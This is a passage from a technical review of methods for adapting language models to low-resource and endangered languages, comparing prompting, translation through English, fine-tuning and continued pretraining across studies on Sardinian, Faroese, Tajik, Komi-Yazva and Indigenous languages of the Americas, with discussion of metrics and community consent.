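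Some of these results have already changed with better models. Razumovskaia and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use different models for each method, so their results partly reflect differences between the models. When they later prompted Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 57.0 on Marathi intents, up from 48.3 for GPT-3.5. In Amharic it scored 26.6, below the 30.0 of a small fine-tuned model. It also took about 14 seconds per request, while the fine-tuned models took less than a tenth of a second. None of the three studies tested a model from 2026. Since GPT-5.5 translates Tigrinya and Dzongkha well, prompting it would probably beat most of the fine-tuned models described here.

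### Translating the input into English first

If a model is good at a task in English, a separate translator can first turn the input into English. The translator then has to turn the model's answer back into the original language, unless the answer is a label or a number.

Toukmaji and Flanigan tested translation through English, using No Language Left Behind as the translator, and the results depended on the kind of answer required. With Phi-2, translation raised accuracy on Hausa maths problems from 2% to 11%. But the model's score for finding names in Hausa text fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and its score for summaries fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Both scores depend on matching Hausa wording, which translating into English and back can easily change.

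Translation helps most in languages the model handles poorly. Razumovskaia and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that it raised GPT-3.5's score on Amharic intents from 19.2 to 32.3, compared with 26.1 for a small model fine-tuned on 100 examples. In Marathi, translation made almost no difference. In Spanish, which GPT-3.5 already handled well, it lowered the score from 58.3 to 48.0, presumably because the translator introduced errors.

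Li and colleagues left this method out. They wanted to teach the models the languages themselves, and three of their five rare-script languages had no reliable translator. But for the other languages, they took their word lists from No Language Left Behind, which could have translated the whole sentence.

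## Can adaptation replace pretraining on the language?

So far, adaptation can't replace pretraining on the language. In the most direct comparison, a model given both retrieved examples and fine-tuning was worse at writing 20 difficult languages than a version given only continued pretraining. But continued pretraining doesn't always need a lot of text. For Sardinian, it brought a large improvement with about 11.5 million tokens and one consumer graphics card, probably because the model had already learned Italian.

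### How Meta added languages to Llama

Alastruey and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and first expanded its vocabulary. The original 128,000 tokens suited a few large languages but split text in most others into small pieces. The researchers added another 128,000 by the usual method of merging tokens that often occur together, applied to a balanced sample of text from about 1,500 languages.

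Suppose the old tokenizer cut the Swahili word *ninasoma* into *nin*, *as* and *oma*. If *as* and *oma* often appear side by side, *asoma* becomes a token, and later *ninasoma* may become one too. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a new token's list starts as the average of its parts' lists, so the model doesn't have to learn the token from scratch.

The researchers also changed the rule for splitting text into words, which had worked badly for rare scripts and accented letters. Across 212 languages, the average FLORES+ sentence shrank from 80.7 tokens to 44.8. To test the effect, they trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the same text, one with each tokenizer. The new tokenizer, with its larger vocabulary, raised the average score from 17.8 to 22.5 chrF++ for translation into the languages and from 35.9 to 38.7 for translation into English. The least-resourced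 languages gained less, 2.8 and 1.6 points respectively.

The main model was then trained in two stages. The first updated only the weights that handle input and output tokens, for 10,000 steps on 80 GPUs. The second updated all the weights, for up to 50,000 more steps on 256 GPUs. Some of the training data was ordinary text preceded by the name of its language, so that the model would learn to connect the two. The rest was translations, each with an instruction that named both languages.

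Besides Bibles and web text, the collection contained about two billion dictionary entries in roughly 1,000 languages and more than 100 million machine translations of web text. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding machine translations raised the score for translating into the least-resourced languages from 20.0 to 24.3, and the score for translating from them into English from 38.2 to 41.3.

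Human raters gave the finished system's translations an average score of 2.99 out of 5 across 18 directions from a better-resourced language into a less-resourced one. The strongest existing system in the comparison averaged 1.61. The finished system still failed almost completely in a few cases, such as Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

### The same help for both models

Alastruey and colleagues tested whether the translated sentences would have worked just as well in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. They adapted two models in the same way. One was the original Llama 3.1 8B, and the other had the new vocabulary and the continued pretraining but not the later fine-tuning on languages with very little data.

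The study covered 20 languages that the pretrained model still handled badly, including Bambara, Wolof, Shan and Yucatec Maya, and five better-resourced ones, such as Swahili and Burmese. The adaptation data ranged from 11,000 examples for Ngambay, a language of Chad, to 300,000 for Swahili. Most were sentences, with some dictionary entries and paragraphs. Each model was fine-tuned on all 25 languages at once, in both translation directions. For retrieval, a program searched the same data for examples that shared words with the input.

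These are the chrF++ scores on BOUQuET for translation from English into the 20 hardest languages:

| Help | Llama 3.1 8B | With continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.35 | 24.12 |
| Retrieved examples | 17.50 | 26.79 |
| Retrieved examples and fine-tuning | 20.11 | 29.25 |

Adaptation more than doubled the original model's score but left it four points below the unadapted pretrained model. When both models received both kinds of adaptation, the gap between them shrank from 14.8 points to 9.1, a reduction of a little under 40%. In the five better-resourced languages, the fully adapted Llama scored 33.2 and the unadapted pretrained model scored 43.0.

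This is the clearest evidence on the question because both models come from the same original model and were given the same examples and the same test. Most comparisons in this field set an adapted model against a different system, which may be better for many other reasons. Much of the adaptation data also came from the collection used for continued pretraining, so access to those sentences can't explain the pretrained model's lead. That lead must come from some combination of the other text, the larger vocabulary and much longer training, which the experiment doesn't separate.

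The choice of languages, if anything, worked against continued pretraining, since the researchers picked ones where it had achieved least.

### Translation into English

The results for translating the 20 languages into English follow a different pattern:

| Help | Llama 3.1 8B | With continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.71 | 29.92 |
| Retrieved examples | 22.93 | 36.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.39 | 29.03 |
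| Both | 27.94 | 36.67 |

For the pretrained model, retrieval accounted for nearly all the improvement, while fine-tuning alone made translation slightly worse. In the five better-resourced languages, fine-tuning lowered the score from 48.4 to 42.7. Alastruey and colleagues suspect the same overfitting to repeated English sentences that Google's researchers found with SMOL. The original Llama gained 5.7 points from fine-tuning, perhaps because it started so low that what it learned outweighed any harm from overfitting.

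Retrieval added 6.3 points to the score of the model with continued pretraining but only 2.2 to the original model's. This is probably because a model has to match the words in an example to the words in its translation, which is easier if it already knows some of them. Continued pretraining therefore seems to make prompting more useful for understanding a language.

The original Llama gained more from retrieval when writing in these languages (8.2 points against 2.7). Without examples, it seems to have often written in the wrong language. On a quality measure that penalises this, it scored 0.02 without examples and 0.10 with them. Examples can correct that mistake without teaching the model much vocabulary, as they did when Gemini switched to the right script for Tamazight.

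### Was the fine-tuning strong enough?

The experiment may understate what fine-tuning can do, because its learning rate was one fiftieth of the rate used in continued pretraining and a single model was trained on 25 languages at once. In another test, Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one language at a time, with a separate model for each direction. They used Bambara, Ganda, Mossi, Wolof and Yoruba, all among the 20 hardest languages.

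The training data, roughly 300,000 tokens per language, combined SMOL with MeDLEy, a set of about 2,200 sentences that Meta had professionals translate into 109 languages. The average score for translation into the five languages rose by almost 20 points, from 8.5 to 28.1 chrF++. In the 20-language experiment, retrieval and fine-tuning together raised the score by 11 points from a similar starting score.

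Even so, the tuned Llama did worse than No Language Left Behind, which had trained on all five languages and has fewer than half as many parameters. Without further tuning, No Language Left Behind scored 31.8 into the languages and 39.4 into English, where the tuned Llama scored 29.0. So careful fine-tuning on a few thousand good sentences can bring a model's writing in a language fairly close to that of a system trained on it, but the model's understanding of the language stays much further behind. This fits the earlier evidence that a small set of sentences covers common spellings and endings well but most of the vocabulary badly.

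The 20-language experiment has other limits that are harder to address. It covers only one model family, one size and one task, so its results may not hold for classification, where a model can succeed by recognising a few words. It also used more data than many languages have. Even Ngambay had more than ten times as many examples as the 863 sentences in SMOLSENT, and many languages have no translated text beyond parts of the Bible. With less data, adaptation would probably fall further short.

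### Sardinian on one graphics card

Few communities could pay for 256 GPUs, but a project for a single language can be much smaller. *LLiMba* (Ballore, 2026) adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model, to Sardinian, an endangered language with about a million speakers. After cleaning, the training text came to 11.5 million tokens from news and cultural websites, Wikipedia, translated novels and poetry. If a Sardinian word takes two or three tokens, that is about five million words, or roughly six Bibles.

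Continued pretraining made two passes over this text and took about five and a half hours on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It updated all the model's weights, not just small added matrices. Memory was the main obstacle, because the training program normally stores extra numbers for every weight. Ballore used a version that stores these numbers less precisely, in about a quarter of the space.

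Fine-tuning followed, on about 12,700 instructions and answers. These are the chrF scores on FLORES-200:

| Direction | Original model | After continued pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Sardinian | 27.4 | 47.8 | 56.8 |
| Italian to Sardinian | 27.5 | 44.8 | 52.1 |
| Sardinian to English | 44.6 | 62.8 | 64.6 |
| Sardinian to Italian | 33.4 | 48.8 | 47.3 |

Continued pretraining produced most of the gain in every direction, and all of it for Sardinian to Italian. For translation into Sardinian, fine-tuning added 9 points to the 20 from continued pretraining, so Ballore understates its contribution there by describing it as an order of magnitude smaller. The last column shows the best of five ways of fine-tuning. The other four scored between 50.2 and 54.6 when translating from English.

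The fine-tuning was not small-scale either. It used 12.8 million tokens, slightly more than all the Sardinian text in the pretraining stage, and nearly all of them came from conversations translated into Sardinian with No Language Left Behind. This approach wouldn't be possible for a language without a working machine translation system. All five tuned versions started from the pretrained model, so they don't show how well fine-tuning alone would have worked.

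The model was unreliable despite its high scores. When asked to describe Sardinian culture, the best version produced several plausible words, such as *cungafròngias*, that a native speaker could not match to any known form. Another version produced the false claim that a Sardinian singing tradition had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The unrecognized words show that the model had learned how Sardinian words are built before it had learned enough of the actual words.

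### What a well-resourced relative contributes

Sardinian and Italian both descend from Latin, and Qwen's pretraining included a lot of Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. One of the test prompts asked about *sa cultura sarda*, "Sardinian culture", which in Italian is *la cultura sarda*.

The last two words are identical in both languages. The model already associates *cultura* with its meaning and predicts that the adjective will follow the noun and that both will end in *-a*. It still has to learn that the Sardinian article here is *sa* where Italian has *la*. Each time *sa* appears before a familiar noun, training can link it to a pattern the model has already learned from Italian. According to Ballore, the task shrinks to learning Sardinian vocabulary, spelling and idiom, because the model doesn't have to learn a language family from scratch.

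The resemblance can also cause errors. Without adaptation, models asked a question in Sardinian often answer in Italian or Spanish. To help the model tell the languages apart, Ballore added 2.4 million tokens of Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan to the Sardinian text. Some of the fine-tuning data still contained Italian sentence structures with Sardinian words.

A Tibetan project from 2025 used the same family of 3-billion-parameter models and the same two stages, but got much poorer results. According to Ballore, it scored 0.26 BLEU translating from Chinese into Tibetan, while the Sardinian model scored 28.5 translating from English. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because BLEU counts matching words and Tibetan doesn't put spaces between words. But Tibetan has no close relative among Qwen's main languages, and its script breaks into single bytes, so the model had far less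 to build on.

Neither project can show how much a related language helps, because Qwen was already trained on Italian and nobody can undo that. Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025), in *Family Matters*, avoided this problem by starting with two small models, of 135 million and 360 million parameters, trained on English. They trained some copies on a Scandinavian language and then on 95 million tokens of Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, and trained other copies directly on Faroese.

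One of their measures was perplexity, which they calculated on Faroese text that the models had not seen:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick from four equally likely ones, so lower is better. The other measures show how often a model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a faulty one, and to a right answer about a text than to a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the larger model when all its weights were trained:

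| Language before Faroese | Perplexity | Correct sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.20 | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| Danish | 3.74 | 90.2% | 74.3% |
| Icelandic | 3.69 | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 3.91 | 90.1% | 70.3% |

Before any Faroese training, the English model chose the grammatical sentence 61% of the time and the correct comprehension answer 57% of the time. Most of the improvement in grammar therefore came from the Faroese text, and training first on a related language added only one or two points. The gain in comprehension from the related language was larger in this table but inconsistent. When the smaller model was trained with LoRA, starting from Icelandic lowered its comprehension score from 64.1% to 63.0%.

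How much a related language helps depends on more than its closeness to the target language. Icelandic words resemble Faroese words most, but Danish, which had more than twice as much training text in the experiment, did about as well. Nynorsk had the least text of the Scandinavian languages and usually helped least. The researchers also trained a separate model on each language and combined the resulting weight changes. When they trained all the weights, starting from the combination gave slightly lower perplexity than starting from a model trained on any single related language.

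Kunz and colleagues repeated the test with two languages that have even less text. For Northern Sámi, training first on its relatives Finnish or Estonian gave lower perplexity than training first on Swedish or Norwegian, which most Sámi speakers also use. For Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language spoken in Germany, Czech and Polish worked better than German. This suggests that being related to the target language helps more than sharing borrowed words with it, although perplexity doesn't measure whether the model's text makes sense.

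Two linguists rated the models' Faroese output on a scale from 0 to 5, giving about 3.9 for vocabulary and 3.6 for grammar, but only about 2.9 for meaning and coherence. The adapted models also scored far below Apertus-8B, a general multilingual model more than 20 times the size of the larger adapted model, at translating from English. Pretraining on the language was not enough to make a tiny model a good translator, because translation also requires a good understanding of English.

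### Tajik, with a stronger starting point

Continued pretraining might help less as the original model improves. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *Soro* with Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. They chose Gemma 3, Google's open model from 2025, because it was already the best of the open models they tried on Tajik and needed the fewest tokens per word.

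They collected 1.9 billion tokens, about 165 times the amount Ballore had for Sardinian. Their text included websites, PDF documents, school textbooks and educational pages that Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated from English. LoRA was enough for this stage, but with a high rank and the token representations trained in full. Training took 38 hours for the 12-billion-parameter model and 47 for the 27-billion one, on eight GPUs. At the rental price quoted earlier, each run would cost around $1,000.

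The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 40,000 Tajik examples written by Gemini, and averaged the resulting weights with the original Gemma's in a ratio of four to one. This recovered some general knowledge that the training had weakened. On six sets of four-option questions, average accuracy rose as follows:

| Model size | Original Gemma 3 | After Tajik training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
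| 12 billion | 50.4% | 58.2% | +7.8 |
| 27 billion | 55.8% | 63.8% | +8.0 |

The larger model was better at Tajik at the start and still improved as much as the smaller one. The smaller model outperformed the original 27-billion-parameter model, which matters for schools with weak hardware and unreliable connections. A compressed version needs only 6.6 gigabytes of memory.

Part of the gain may come from knowledge of the curriculum. Two of the question sets came from school textbooks for the same grades as those in the training text, so a model could improve by learning Tajik history without getting better at Tajik. But accuracy also rose by more than ten points on university entrance exam questions about grammar, spelling and vocabulary. As with Sardinian, the results don't show how much fine-tuning would have achieved without continued pretraining.

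### Would a better model make it unnecessary?

The strongest challenge to continued pretraining is a model that does well without it. On BOUQuET, Alastruey and colleagues compared their finished 8-billion-parameter system with larger general-purpose models. These are chrF++ scores for translation from English, with languages grouped by how many parallel items the researchers had found:

| Parallel items | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Finished Meta system, 8B |
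|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 1 million | 13.1 | 23.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 12.6 |

In the middle group, using the larger Llama gave about 70% of the gain that Meta's system achieved with additional training. In the bottom group, the larger Llama did better than Meta's system. All the scores in that group are probably too low for usable translations, but the pattern makes sense because continued pretraining can do little for a language with almost no text to train on.

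Results from commercial models can't settle the question. GPT-5.5 translates Tigrinya and Dzongkha far better than GPT-4o did, but as with the improvement in Fijian, outsiders can't tell whether the company added text in those languages to the pretraining data. If it did, the improvement is a result of pretraining on them.

To show convincingly that adaptation can replace pretraining on a language, researchers would need a strong model whose training text is public and contains little of that language. They would continue pretraining one copy on the language and give another only retrieved examples and fine-tuning. Speakers would then have to judge the two copies equally good at translating into and out of the language.

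## Why do methods for endangered languages remain weak?

Endangered languages have little usable text, and what exists is often of the wrong kind. Many also have no settled spelling and have verbs with dozens of forms. Stronger models cope better with both problems, but researchers still need a community's permission to use its recordings and people who can judge the output.

### Few sentences survive cleaning

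Published grammars contain translated sentences that a linguist has checked, but extracting clean copies of them automatically can leave very few. For their reinforcement learning experiment, Šnajdr and colleagues used only grammars with an open licence and available source files, in which a program could find the examples by their formatting commands. They kept sentences of 6 to 50 words. They also tried a stricter filter that removed sentences containing typesetting debris, such as stray digits, underscores and ellipses. This left as few as 11 sentences for Japhug, a language of southwestern China, and 20 for Kalamang, so they dropped the filter and kept the noisy sentences.

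Those counts are low because the extracted text was messy. Visser's book has more than a thousand Kalamang examples, and someone with time to clean them by hand could probably recover many more than 20. But the looser filter didn't produce much either. The seven languages with training data from grammars had 9,695 pairs in total. Each sentence appeared once per translation direction, so that is roughly 700 sentences per language. The six-word minimum alone would probably discard about half of the sentences in Parshakov's Komi-Yazva corpus, which average 5.55 words.

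Some languages have far more text on paper than online. Ferra.ru's *В Югре нейросеть научили озвучивать мансийские фразы* (2026) reports that specialists in western Siberia have digitised about 400 books in Mansi, a language related to Hungarian. Those books could easily contain more than the 40,000 sentences that Bathla and colleagues used for back-translation, though the model would first need some ability in Mansi.

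The tests with Bible verses in prompts showed that Bible text can be a poor guide to other subjects. Small Wikipedias have few readers to correct mistakes, so a model may learn from articles whose authors barely speak the language.

### Captions in five languages of the Americas

Some of the best recent evidence on how much the kind of text matters comes from AmericasNLP, a workshop series on language technology for Indigenous languages that holds regular competitions. In 2026, teams had to caption photographs of Indigenous cultures in the languages of those cultures. The organisers chose captions because communities want teaching materials about their own lives, and such materials are slow and expensive to make. Teams had only 50 captioned images per language for development.

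*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight teams entered 27 systems and that the task "remains largely unsolved". The best captions were understandable, but they lacked detail and often missed what was culturally specific in the picture.

A team from the University of Florida won overall by coming second in all five languages. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, describe a system with two steps. An open model that reads images wrote a Spanish caption, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it. The translation prompt included up to 80 translated sentences, which a program found with BM25, and up to 49 of the development captions. These are the chrF++ scores:

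| Language | Translated sentences to search | Development score | Official test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orizaba Nahuatl (Mexico) | 16,145 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| Guaraní (Paraguay) | 53,183 | 48.2 | 23.1 |
| Yucatec Maya (Mexico) | 0 | 26.3 | 21.1 |
| Bribri (Costa Rica) | 7,508 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Wixárika (Mexico) | 8,966 | 19.0 | 17.6 |

Scores near 20 are less worrying in captioning than in translation, because a photograph has many correct captions and even a fluent speaker's would share only part of its wording with the reference. The Spanish step also caused errors. Dhawan and colleagues attribute about 54% of the remaining mistakes in Guaraní to the model that described the image.

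The Guaraní score fell by more than half between development and the official test. When the system captioned a development image, its prompt contained the other 49 development captions, which Dhawan and colleagues warn can inflate the score. That can't fully explain the drop, because the same prompt design scored only 20.8 when the program searched only real translations. The other 27 points came from adding about 27,000 synthetic sentence pairs with caption-like vocabulary, and that gain almost disappeared in the official test. The synthetic pairs evidently resembled the development captions more than the test captions, though the study does not establish how. A community that saw only the development score would have expected a much better system.

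Dhawan and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the available text and the task holds back the smallest languages more than the choice of model does. In Nahuatl, the system scored 16.6 with 40 retrieved sentences and no captions in the prompt, and 16.4 with 80 sentences. Adding 20 development captions to the 40 sentences raised the score to 25.7. The official test score was almost the same, so the gain was real. Captions helped less in Wixárika, where the score rose from 16.6 to 19.0. Most of the available Wixárika text is narrative or literary, and a glossary of cultural objects did not help.

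The human evaluation for Yucatec Maya complicates that conclusion. Lara and Raval (2026) report in *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning* that their entry, GPT-5.5 with no examples, came first. The Florida system, which used an older model with 49 captions in the prompt, came second. Yucatec Maya has hundreds of thousands of speakers, so GPT-5.5's training data may contain more of it than of Bribri or Wixárika.

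### One verb and its spellings

The Nahuatl word *nimitztlazohtla* means "I love you" and combines *ni-* ("I"), *mitz-* ("you", as the object) and *tlazohtla* ("love"). The verb always marks both who acts and who is affected. Six subjects and six objects make 36 combinations, or 28 without the eight that pair "I" or "we" with "I" or "we", or "you" with "you". Across three tenses, a single verb therefore has 84 forms, not counting markers of direction or respect.

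Ten example sentences could show only a small fraction of these forms. A model doesn't need to see them all, because it can combine parts, as with the Swahili verb *ninasoma*. But parts can change when they are combined. In the Nahuatl verb *quitlazohtla*, "she loves him", the object marker is *qui-*. A model that simply added *ni-* to the front would write *niquitlazohtla*, but the correct form for "I love him" is *nictlazohtla*. To prevent this mistake, the prompt would have to include the correct form or another verb that behaves the same way.

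Spelling multiplies the problem. Some writers spell "I love you" as *nimitstlasojtla*, with *s* for *z* and *j* for *h*. A reader would recognise the word at once, but chrF sees two rather different strings:

| Sequence length | Shared | Total in each spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |

Averaging the six shares gives a score of 33.6. The Swahili verb with the wrong person scored 61.8, so chrF penalized a harmless spelling difference far more than a real error. This can affect which systems people judge. Dhawan (2026), in *Team Gators Wins the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task*, explains that the finalists were selected by chrF++ before people rated captions from 1 to 5. A system that wrote good Nahuatl in another spelling could have been eliminated before anyone read its captions.

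Even differences that readers cannot see can lower a system's score. A computer can store *ë* as one character or as an *e* followed by a separate pair of dots. Gemini's Bribri output used the first form, and the reference captions used the second. When the Florida team converted the output to match, Gemini's development score rose from 11.5 to 17.0. Adding instructions about Bribri grammar, such as putting the verb last, raised it to 20.0. The encoding change therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement.

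A large related language can make up for some of this, as Italian did for Sardinian, but few endangered languages have one. Bribri's relatives in Central America and Colombia are all small. Komi-Yazva has two larger relatives, Komi-Zyrian and Komi-Permyak, but both have far less text than Italian.

### Quality and reliability in Komi-Yazva

Komi-Yazva shows how hard it is to measure progress with so little data. Parshakov tested the ten models with zero, four and eight examples, and measured the quality of the translations separately from how often a model produced a usable one at all. Most studies combine the two.

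To test the models, Parshakov divided the 74 stories into five groups and translated each group with examples from the other four. A program checked the answers and rejected any that contained copied text or added commentary, were in the wrong language, or spelled the original in different letters. It tried again before recording a failure. The table gives results for the four strongest models.

| Model | chrF with 8 examples | Lowest and highest group | Failures with 0 examples | Failures with 4 | Failures with 8 |
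|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.1 | 47.8 to 58.2 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.4 | 39.9 to 53.2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 42.5 | 37.4 to 49.1 | 117 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2 | 27.2 to 40.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini gave the best translations but failed more often than Claude or GPT-5.4. Six weaker models almost never failed, but this is little evidence that they translate well, because a fluent Russian sentence with the wrong meaning passes every check.

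The chrF scores appear to cover only the outputs that passed. If each failure counted as zero, Gemini's score with eight examples would drop from 52.1 to about 49.7, still ahead of Claude's 46.1. Without examples, Grok would drop from 21.4 to about 15.9 and lose third place to GPT-5.4. Some failures are also less serious than others, since a person can delete an unwanted explanation in seconds but can do nothing with a sentence the model has copied.

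The small corpus makes every score uncertain. Gemini's score varies by 10 points from one group of stories to another and Claude's by 13, while their averages differ by less than 6. One story supplies 75 of the 457 sentences. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves because every model translated the same stories, but a new set of stories could still produce quite different results.

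Parshakov also used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, Gemini scored 3.27 and Claude 2.62, and no other model reached 2.5. The judge ranked the models in much the same order as chrF did, which makes the ranking more credible, but neither can replace evaluation by someone who understands the original story.

### Output in the wrong language

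Parshakov's program could catch output in the wrong language because the right language was Russian, which is easy to detect. To check translations into Komi-Yazva, it would have to distinguish Komi-Yazva from Komi-Zyrian and Komi-Permyak. Language detectors are bad at distinguishing such closely related languages, as Penedo and colleagues found when they sorted web text. Output in Komi-Zyrian might pass the check, and shared words could even give it a respectable chrF score.

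Models may write in a larger language when they should use an endangered one. Gemini apparently wrote Igbo when Lu and colleagues asked for Oro, and models that receive a question in Sardinian often answer in Italian or Spanish. Models are better at the larger language, and the two languages look alike to anyone who speaks neither.

Models may also decline to answer. Parshakov cites a 2025 study of endangered Uralic languages by Yehor Tereshchenko and colleagues, in which OpenAI's reasoning models refused translation requests less often than its other models did. Refusals make a system less useful, but they are easier to notice than a confident answer in the wrong language.

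### Who can check the output?

Koryak, a language of the Kamchatka peninsula in Russia's far east, has fewer than 2,500 speakers. *Может ли ИИ спасти вымирающий язык?* ("Can AI save a dying language?", CNews, July 2026) reported on a test at Kamchatka State University in which a researcher asked a chatbot, apparently DeepSeek, to speak Koryak. The result fell well short of the headlines about AI rescuing dying languages. A search found no publication by the researchers, and without their prompts and the chatbot's answers, the test is weak evidence. It doesn't show whether the chatbot used bad grammar, invented words or slipped into another language, or whether a few examples would have helped.

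For some languages, even a well-documented test would be nearly impossible. Itelmen, also from Kamchatka, and Medny Aleut have one speaker each, according to ПАИ's *Самые редкие языки в России*, so no other speaker can judge whether an unusual phrase is a mistake, a dialect form or a personal habit.

When speakers are available to evaluate translations, it matters what they are asked. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2024 Shared Task on Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, 2024) reports that evaluators rated Bribri translations for both meaning and fluency. Separate ratings would catch a case like the Oro sentence that looked right but meant nothing. A year later, the organisers added a separate competition to design better automatic metrics, described in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025). Speakers' ratings are still needed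 to show that a new metric works.

Those ratings take time. Parshakov's experiment produced up to 13,710 translations (ten models, three prompts and 457 sentences). One bilingual speaker, spending a minute on each, would need about 228 hours to rate them, or nearly six working weeks. Rating 50 translations from each of the two best models would take less than two hours and show whether the best output is any good, which is the most practical question.

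But a speaker could spend those two hours in other ways. At two minutes a sentence, they could translate about 50 new sentences, and the first 50 examples in a prompt tend to bring the largest gains. They could also teach a class or record a story. In a small community, the same few people usually do all of these things, so paying them a fair wage doesn't remove the competing demands on their time.

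### Who owns the stories?

The Komi-Yazva sentences come from stories that people in the Perm region told the linguist Vasily Lytkin, who published them in 1961. Anyone can now download the sentences from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The storytellers could not have agreed to this use, since nobody could have described it to them.

Šnajdr and colleagues chose grammars under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse a text if they credit it. The licence shows that the copyright holder, usually the linguist or publisher, permits reuse, but not whether the speakers whose sentences fill the book would want a company to train a model on them. If speakers change their minds after a model has been trained on the text, deleting the file won't change the model.

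In *Этический аспект использования технологий искусственного интеллекта в области сохранения языков коренных народов* (2025), Kolomatsky and Korovina argue that communities may object to AI projects for Indigenous languages that don't set out to revive a language or preserve its heritage. The successful projects they cite are ones that Indigenous people created or actively support. These hand-picked examples can't prove that community leadership causes success, but it is reasonable to expect a connection because the people who can give permission are often the same ones who can spot errors. Brookings' *Can small language models revitalize indigenous languages* also warns that models built without communities may be inaccurate in the local context.

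Communities want different things, and many want more technology. In Russia's Komi Republic, residents who want to speak and develop their language asked for new features in Yandex's translator, according to БНК's *Коми язык планируют «оживить» за счет цифровых проектов «Яндекса»*. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the network Indigenous in AI, leads a project on speech recognition for more than 200 Indigenous languages of North America, according to NBCU Academy's *How Indigenous Engineers Are Using AI to Preserve Their Culture*. Running Wolf expects most Native American languages in the United States to disappear within five to ten years, which makes waiting for perfect tools risky too.

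Support for technology can come with conditions. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* describes educational tools that Indigenous researchers are developing under the oversight of traditional speakers. This oversight gives speakers a say in what a tool teaches, which a licence on a downloaded text does not.

### Tools that ask less of the model

A tool can be useful without a model that writes the language freely. Jared Coleman, a member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, has developed tools for Owens Valley Paiute, the critically endangered language of Coleman's ancestors (Hardesty, 2024, *Imagine Hearing A Distant Relative Telling Stories in a Nearly Forgotten Language*). Šnajdr and colleagues list Coleman's work among systems that combine a language model with hand-written rules. In such a system, the model can handle the English while the rules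 build the sentence in the other language. This prevents invented words and endings, but the system can produce only the kinds of sentences that someone has written rules for.

Kamchatka State University, where the Koryak test took place, has also developed a mobile app for learning the language. Fayzrakhmanova describes the app in *Цифровая надежда ревитализации исчезающих языков Камчатки* (2024). A learning app can use words and phrases that speakers have already checked, so it doesn't need a chatbot fluent in Koryak.

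The Mansi project in Siberia has similarly limited aims. Its model reads short phrases aloud, and earlier models made mistakes even with these. When a person writes the phrase, the model can only get the pronunciation wrong, and a speaker can check a few hundred recordings in an afternoon.

The evidence that these tools help anyone learn is weak because most of it comes from descriptions by developers or the press. Some researchers have started to study usefulness directly. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), which presents an open translation system for an Amazonian language, cites an earlier human evaluation of the usefulness of machine translators for Nheengatu and Guarani Mbya.

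The same approach would suit the AmericasNLP captions. A teacher in a Bribri school might well find a flawed caption useful as a first draft, or might spend longer fixing it than writing a new one. A chrF++ score of 17.9 doesn't show which is faster, but timing a few teachers at both tasks would.
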